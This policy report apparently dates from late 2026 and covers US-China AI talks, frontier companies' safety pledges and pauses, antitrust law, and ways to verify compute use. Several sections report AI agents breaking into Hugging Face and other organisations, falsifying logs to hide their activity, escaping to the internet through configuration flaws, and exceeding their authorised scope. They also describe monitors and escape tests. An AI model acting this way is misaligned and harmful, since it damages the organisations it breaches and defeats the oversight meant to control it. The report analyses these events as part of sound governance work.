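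In its account of the summit, published late on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It added that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

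Chinese officials did not use the term in their own statements. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) calls the arrangement the "China-US AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI".

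The difference in wording has few consequences for now. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but the Trump administration applies the word to AI in general, so both names cover the same systems. The difference could matter once officials have to define which incidents count, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that an ordinary chatbot or drone was not "super intelligence".

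Guo also said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and described the talks with Washington as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". If Beijing sees the dialogue as a product of good relations, it may suspend the dialogue when relations worsen, as it did with military talks in 2022.

Bessent described the American aims more fully in a speech on 10 November. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control of them.

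The September agreement commits the two governments to hold meetings and set up a line of communication, but it does not require either to report any particular event. Although each government can see whether the other attends and answers, it cannot see which incidents the other has kept to itself.

### What a working incident channel needs

A government can warn a rival only about incidents it knows of, and most would begin inside a company. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

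Some rules for reporting incidents exist, but they are not well suited to warning another government. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. A warning that reached Beijing after 15 days would be too late to prevent a misunderstanding. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, but that rule applies to the victims of an attack and not necessarily to a developer whose model had escaped its control.

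The developer may not know what happened either. According to VOA, the agents that entered Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, the records investigators use to reconstruct what a system did. A government that relied on such logs could unknowingly pass on a false reassurance.

The two governments also need a threshold for notifying each other, and experts disagree about where to set it. Triolo thinks notice will probably be required when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold allows warning before real damage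 occurs, but it also means many more messages, each of which may embarrass a company or a ministry.

Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel works much better for accidents, because a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to report it. The receiving government, though, sees only an intrusion and must decide whether to believe it was an accident. Sisson adds that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

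Technical staff would have to judge incidents and explain them to each other. Triolo suggests basing these staff in the countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. The obvious American choice is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls. Chinese officials might hesitate to describe a failure in their most advanced model to a department that is trying to restrict it.

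This hesitation is a form of the transparency–security trade-off. A useful report might reveal what an unreleased model can do, which security flaw it exploited or how its developer found out. The receiving government could then use the flaw in its own attacks before anyone fixed it. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. A government could limit the damage by reporting the time, the affected systems and the steps taken to stop the incident, without describing how the model works. Those details might be enough to show that an intrusion was unintended.

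A channel between two countries also leaves out other countries. VOA mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and the September agreement would not have required anyone to warn Australia.

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish. Unlike the 1963 hotline, it is not known to have been used in a crisis.

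### The Shenzhen promise on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. His description of the promise varied during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human.

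The broadest of these rules would cover a drone choosing one target or a defence system shooting down one missile. The narrowest would let a general approve an offensive once and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. Centrum.cz raises the same question of whether a commander must confirm each strike or only the whole operation.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. Bessent may have described a real understanding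 that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have overstated a general remark about human control.

Compliance would be hard to check even if the text were clear. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor it. After an attack, an investigator might establish which weapon fired but not whether a human had approved the attack or how carefully they had considered it.

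The promise is also more likely than the nuclear statement to come under pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their adversaries. He expects that without clear limits, commanders in wartime will start relying on the machine's recommendations. A human would still be "involved", but might approve each recommendation in seconds. A force that insisted on slower, more careful approval would fear losing to one that did not.

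Bessent denied that the promise had anything to do with competition. His denial is plausible for the decision to start a war, which takes days or weeks, but much less plausible once the fighting has started and survival can depend on speed.

The two militaries are making slow progress on more ordinary rules. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but The Korea Times, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that differing views within the American administration have delayed it.

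### Chip controls and the November round

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Until then, a company that could not import the chips could rent them in a data centre in a third country. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Bessent, the American official in charge of the dialogue, also runs the Treasury Department, which directed and wrote the new restrictions with the National Security Council, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report published by Mint. He Lifeng is therefore discussing AI safety with an official who is also trying to deny China computing power.

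The summit still went ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another leader. This went better than Geneva. China may also have less to gain now from pressing the issue, since it is trying to build its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the strongest chip they can buy under licence.

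But it was a mild test, because both leaders had reasons to keep the meeting friendly. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts told CNA that Beijing was ready to answer further American restrictions with its own. The dialogue grew out of the trade talks, so a breakdown in those talks could end it even if neither government had a complaint about AI safety.

The next round was due in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and that their teams were working out the agenda and participants, but it named no source for the date. It is unclear whether the round took place and, if so, what it settled. The presidents' conversation at the Shenzhen summit is no substitute for officials agreeing on a threshold and a list of contacts. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the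 G20 summit in Miami.

### Talks between experts

Some of this work can happen outside government. In a Track II dialogue, experts from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments, so they can try out ideas that an official could not safely propose. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019, even when official contacts were poor. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. An incident channel would need a similar glossary, because an official who receives a warning must understand what the sender means by "autonomous agent" or "loss of control".

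The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

The scientists went much further than any government has, partly because their agreement binds nobody. They do not control the laboratories whose work they want to restrict. The agreement shows that Chinese and Western experts can describe the same dangers in the same words, which removes one possible obstacle, but it is weak evidence that their governments would accept the restrictions.

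### Could the two governments agree on more?

The United States and China can each see a proposed limit on AI as a trap. A freeze on capabilities would keep the United States ahead, so Beijing may see it as another form of American chip controls. Washington fears that American companies would obey a limit while Chinese companies evaded it and caught up. Both suspicions can be reasonable at once. For similar reasons, the United States and the Soviet Union rejected each other's proposals to limit multiple-warhead missiles during the SALT talks.

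Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Stafford and Trager's finding that a competitor close behind the leader is hard to win over with rewards supports his view. McGuire still sees some value in the dialogue, as a way for both governments to understand the risks and as a confidence-building measure.

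Others think rivals can still cooperate on safety. Bessent said in his November speech that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" but that they had to show how competition and responsibility could go together. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic first step is for each government to explain which risks it sees and what it can do about them at home. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could make later ones possible.

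The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, goes a little further and proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. His proposal overlaps with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. It also fits Tan's model, in which evidence of a rival's precautions can reduce the pressure to deploy first.

There is a strong case that measures of this kind can coexist with a capability race. The American and Soviet navies followed rules at sea while both were building more ships, and an incident channel requires even less of the two governments. That doesn't mean cooperation on warnings will lead to agreed limits. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that holds this view will share a warning more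 readily than it will accept a limit.

American policy could still change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But if Congress imposed a pause only on American companies, Beijing would get what it wanted without making any concession. To get a Chinese limit in exchange, Washington would have to negotiate before imposing its own pause, and it would need a way to check whether Chinese laboratories had stopped too.

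## Have AI companies kept their commitments while competing?

AI companies have promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they cannot make it safe enough, which no government has promised. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added conditions to this promise about what their competitors do. Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks at a time, after their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Neither stopped as part of an agreement with a rival.

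### The Seoul deadline and OpenAI's competitor clause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

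A month after the deadline, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft and released its final version that August. Some signatories, such as Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, were not on METR's list. Writing a framework is much easier than obeying it, so meeting the deadline is weak evidence of restraint. Each company also set its own thresholds and could revise them.

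OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets levels of dangerous capability, such as "High" and "Critical", and the safeguards that each level requires. When OpenAI announced a revised version in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would do this only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards at a more protective level.

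Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. The third condition is the weakest because, once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the overall risk. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition just when competition was lowering standards. The promise of a public announcement is more useful, because competitors and governments would at least learn that the standard had changed. The changes OpenAI announced in 2026, however, moved towards stricter safeguards.

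### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic published its own framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise.

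Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the second list alone. An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors:

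| What Anthropic must have | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| A highly capable model, finished or imminent, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
| "Strong evidence that all competitors" at or near that level can make strong arguments that their own models are safe | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
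| "Strong evidence that a competitor has implemented a risk mitigation" that is significantly better than Anthropic's and no harder to adopt | To make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's working test for a "highly capable" model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

None of these promises requires a delay when a competitor is close and careless, the situation a race is most likely to produce. The second promise works like a stag hunt, since Anthropic will hold back if it can see that everyone else is doing so. But this requires evidence about all the leading competitors, so one secretive company can release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Better information about rivals' safeguards could therefore lead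 directly to more restraint.

The collective action argument has some merit, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and probably most do. In Tan's model, a player that believes this about itself has an extra reason to go first.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, explains that reaching one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Avoiding the declaration could have given outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

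The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who had pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But the writer accepts that people could easily have thought the company had committed to pause even if others did not, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. A rival or government that relied on the pledge would have made the same mistake.

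Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to seek outside review of these reports. It also promised a public list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Confidence-building measures thus replaced a limit on capability. Anthropic wrote that no developer had yet faced the choice of pausing while others went ahead, so competition had not fully tested the pledge when Anthropic withdrew it after 29 months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

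### What the companies stopped in 2026

A few days later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the company's subsequent slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks in the Preparedness Framework.

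| | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July–August** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; separately, its largest planned training run of this kind | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible cyber abilities |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Followed the discovery that its models had breached outside organisations during tests |
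| **OpenAI, September** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| **OpenAI, September** | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced with the decision | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and these attempts often involve running code. OpenAI's first pause in training was partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Fortune, 2026).

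OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This restraint lasts longer than a pause because it slows work for as long as the rule applies.

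Despite these improvements, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet in September, and OpenAI paused training again, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, though OpenAI said it found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors detecting them. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

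The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, when Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic described its own pauses in a 31 August post about its alignment and security work.

No company is known to have stopped because another did. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but each company was dealing with its own incidents. Rivals would also have found it hard to respond in kind, because they learned of the pauses late. OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August, after it had ended, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company had mentioned pausing some work earlier that month. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, a competitor could have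 believed that training was still paused. The players in the laboratory race, by contrast, saw each move as it happened.

Outsiders have checked little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

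### How long it took to tell those affected

The break-ins tested whether companies would tell the victims promptly. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Anthropic took longer to disclose at least some cases. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu news agency. The oldest breach had therefore gone undisclosed to the public for about three months or more. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the Hugging Face attack as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during an evaluation. That attack may have been the first case to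 become public, but Anthropic's breaches began earlier.

OpenAI's agents had also reached four other services, which the company did not name. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more widely, and by 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. That total shows that the company looked for cases nobody had complained about, but not how long each organisation had waited to be told.

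Slow detection seems to have delayed reporting more than secrecy did. Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run in which a model could use tools. A company must detect an intrusion before it can report it to the victim or to a government incident channel.

Disclosure has since become riskier for companies. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested the claim yet. If companies expect their admissions to be used against them in lawsuits, they may volunteer fewer of them, unless the law also penalizes companies that fail to disclose incidents.

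### Proposals to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI faster than safety research could keep up, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. He called for slowing development rather than halting it. He wanted AI companies to first bring in independent evaluators, then coordinate the pace of development with one another, and he wanted governments to cooperate worldwide after that.

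Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, arguing that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. He distinguished between refusing to sell a faster car until it is safe and giving up on building better cars. The incentive argument is strongest when a product harms its buyer. But the July attack on Hugging Face was not caused by anything it had bought from OpenAI, and customers may still buy a model that endangers other people.

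On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Meta signed two weeks after rejecting the case for a general slowdown, so the six companies could agree to outside scrutiny but not to a slower pace.

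### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside assessment had begun before the summer's incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they work through a problem. The September pledges would give evaluators more access, close to what an employee has.

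Anthropic started first. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explained that the company could not make everything public because some information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions instead. This arrangement resembles the neutral inspector that could ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

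According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

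OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a second test of its monitoring.
- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, as the group explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
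- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

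Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two assessors seemed free to speak to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' copy of an NPR report). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

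The criticism looks right about the September promise. An employee can follow a suspicion from one team to another, while an assessor with a fixed list of files and contacts will mostly find problems in the places OpenAI has agreed to open. But Apollo Research kept the right to say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something and to explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

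Competition helped in this case, because Anthropic's pledge led OpenAI to make the same one on the same day, and both companies acted on it within about two months. OpenAI then delivered a weaker version of what it had pledged and tied it to the White House accord, whose terms are easier to meet, without mentioning Altman's promise. An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but these arrangements don't oblige the company to stop.

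### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they produce. Holland & Knight explain that if AI companies agreed to develop models more slowly, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A law that protects joint research protects them only partly.

Amodei recognised this and wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow AI, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI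 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

The suit has an obvious difficulty, because several executives saying publicly that they favour a slower pace does not amount to an agreement to adopt one, and each company that paused did so after its own incidents. But the suit shows how an open call for restraint, which a confidence-building measure needs, can be used as evidence against those who make it.

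American officials gave the request for a waiver little encouragement. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption from competition law, because the two together could protect them from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected for similar reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

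Companies can cooperate in some ways without an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. In 2014, American regulators stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, alluded to that statement and offered to meet with any laboratory that had concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases.

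Lawyers disagree about those harder cases. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would defend it under a doctrine that allows a restriction when a legitimate joint project needs it. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created their own problem with their choice of words. In his view, they could have proposed common safety protocols, and any slowdown would have been a side effect.

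The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warns that AI companies could face a similar charge if they agreed not to introduce safety measures. This precedent threatens agreements to limit safety measures much more than agreements to meet a minimum safety standard.

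Under competition law, confidence-building measures are therefore generally safer for companies than agreements to limit capabilities. Companies can warn each other about attacks and compare tests at fairly low risk, but agreeing on how fast to build is legally dangerous. A company can still pause alone. The law probably also allows conditional promises like Anthropic's, in which a company watches what others publish and adjusts its own conduct without making an agreement with them. If Congress required every developer to slow down, the companies would not need an agreement.

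### Incidents, law or promises?

The timing suggests that incidents were the main cause of the companies' restraint in 2026. In February, before the public knew of any break-in, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Between July and September, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped work that their agents had shown to be dangerous. OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and the early evidence about Astra partly supports this. But OpenAI began its second pause as soon as a model got out again.

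Safety frameworks helped by setting out how staff should respond to the alarm. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and a significant number of Astra projects stayed on hold until they met the stricter security standard. Without the threshold, managers would have had to argue over each project separately.

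Law explains less of why the companies paused. No known statute required the pauses, and California sued months after the first one. Fear of liability may still have mattered, since breaking into another company's computers can be a crime and an injured company can sue. Politics had more influence on the evaluators. OpenAI wrote only that the assessments supported its commitments under the accord, so ITPro goes too far in reporting that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act. The companies also had money at stake. Clubic reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public at valuations of $1 trillion or more, and another escape could have frightened investors.

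Restraint of this kind does not depend on rivals' cooperation, because a company that loses control of its agents harms itself even if nobody else slows down. That explains why it occurred during a race and why it was brief, since OpenAI resumed once it had repaired the faults it found. Companies lack this incentive when a danger has not yet caused an incident, and Anthropic's original pledge was meant for such dangers. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to an exception, because internal tests prompted it rather than a break-in. But OpenAI withheld only a release, and three days after the news came out it was training its most capable models again.

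## Can limits on AI be checked without exposing secrets?

OpenAI waited three weeks in October 2026 to announce that it had resumed training. A government that had accepted a limit on AI would want to learn of a rival's training run much sooner, without having to give that rival access to its own models. Inspectors could already count chips and visit data centres, but nobody can yet reliably prove to a hostile government what those chips have computed. Recent studies estimate that developing a way to do so would take several years of serious work.

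### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Most proposals for checking AI agreements borrow from nuclear arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it and watch the plants that hold it. National intelligence agencies alert inspectors to suspected secret sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest versions of these systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. However, undiscovered violations would not appear in that record.

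The IAEA's earlier, weaker inspection system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, as it did in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then gave the agency much stronger powers.

Baker concludes that states should build an incomplete verification system for AI early and expand it when they have the political will. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles.

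The nuclear record also suggests that some secrecy objections can be overcome. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The comparison is less helpful once inspectors are inside a data centre, because a chip looks the same whatever model it has trained.

### Chips, power and heat

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, reports that fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips as of 2023. A registry could assign each chip an ID and track it from manufacture to disposal. This would show how much computing power a state has and where, without revealing anything about its models.

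Software could check roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Power use and heat can show that a large data centre exists and is busy. Electricity companies already meter such sites, and infrared images can reveal undeclared ones. But power use alone doesn't show whether a site is training a model, because simulating the climate can draw as much power.

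Detailed measurements can distinguish AI training from other computing when the operator cooperates. Ansari reports that software using data on power, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Operators who want to hide their training are harder to catch. In two 2026 studies that tested this, detection stayed high against most disguises but fell to 43 per cent against one.

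### Checking what the chips computed

A newer approach is to look for any work the operator has not declared. In the preprint *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip. The detector learned only what declared work looked like, such as answering users' requests or standing idle. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among that work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

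This is encouraging, but frontier training runs use many thousands of chips. If 10,000 chips each had a probe with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need a way to combine the signals. The detector can also fail without warning if the operator corrupts the recordings it learned from. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation.

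Inspectors could also record the traffic between computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that convert all data entering or leaving a data centre into short codes, called hashes, and record the time. A hash identifies a piece of data without revealing it. If the operator later hands over the data behind its declared work, anyone can check whether it matches the hashes.

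Inspectors can also use training records to test a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen stretches to see whether they produce the next saved copy. A false account would probably fail, though Ansari describes the methods as still at an early stage.

Rerunning the training requires the model, the code and the data, which are the secrets the developer most wants to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The developer's data would go in, and only the result of the check would come out. This would greatly ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because both sides can examine a program in advance to make sure it releases nothing else, which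 they can't do with a human inspector who may remember what he saw.

Inspectors also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined that protected both sides' secrets. The participants inspected the code together and then ran it on data that each kept private.

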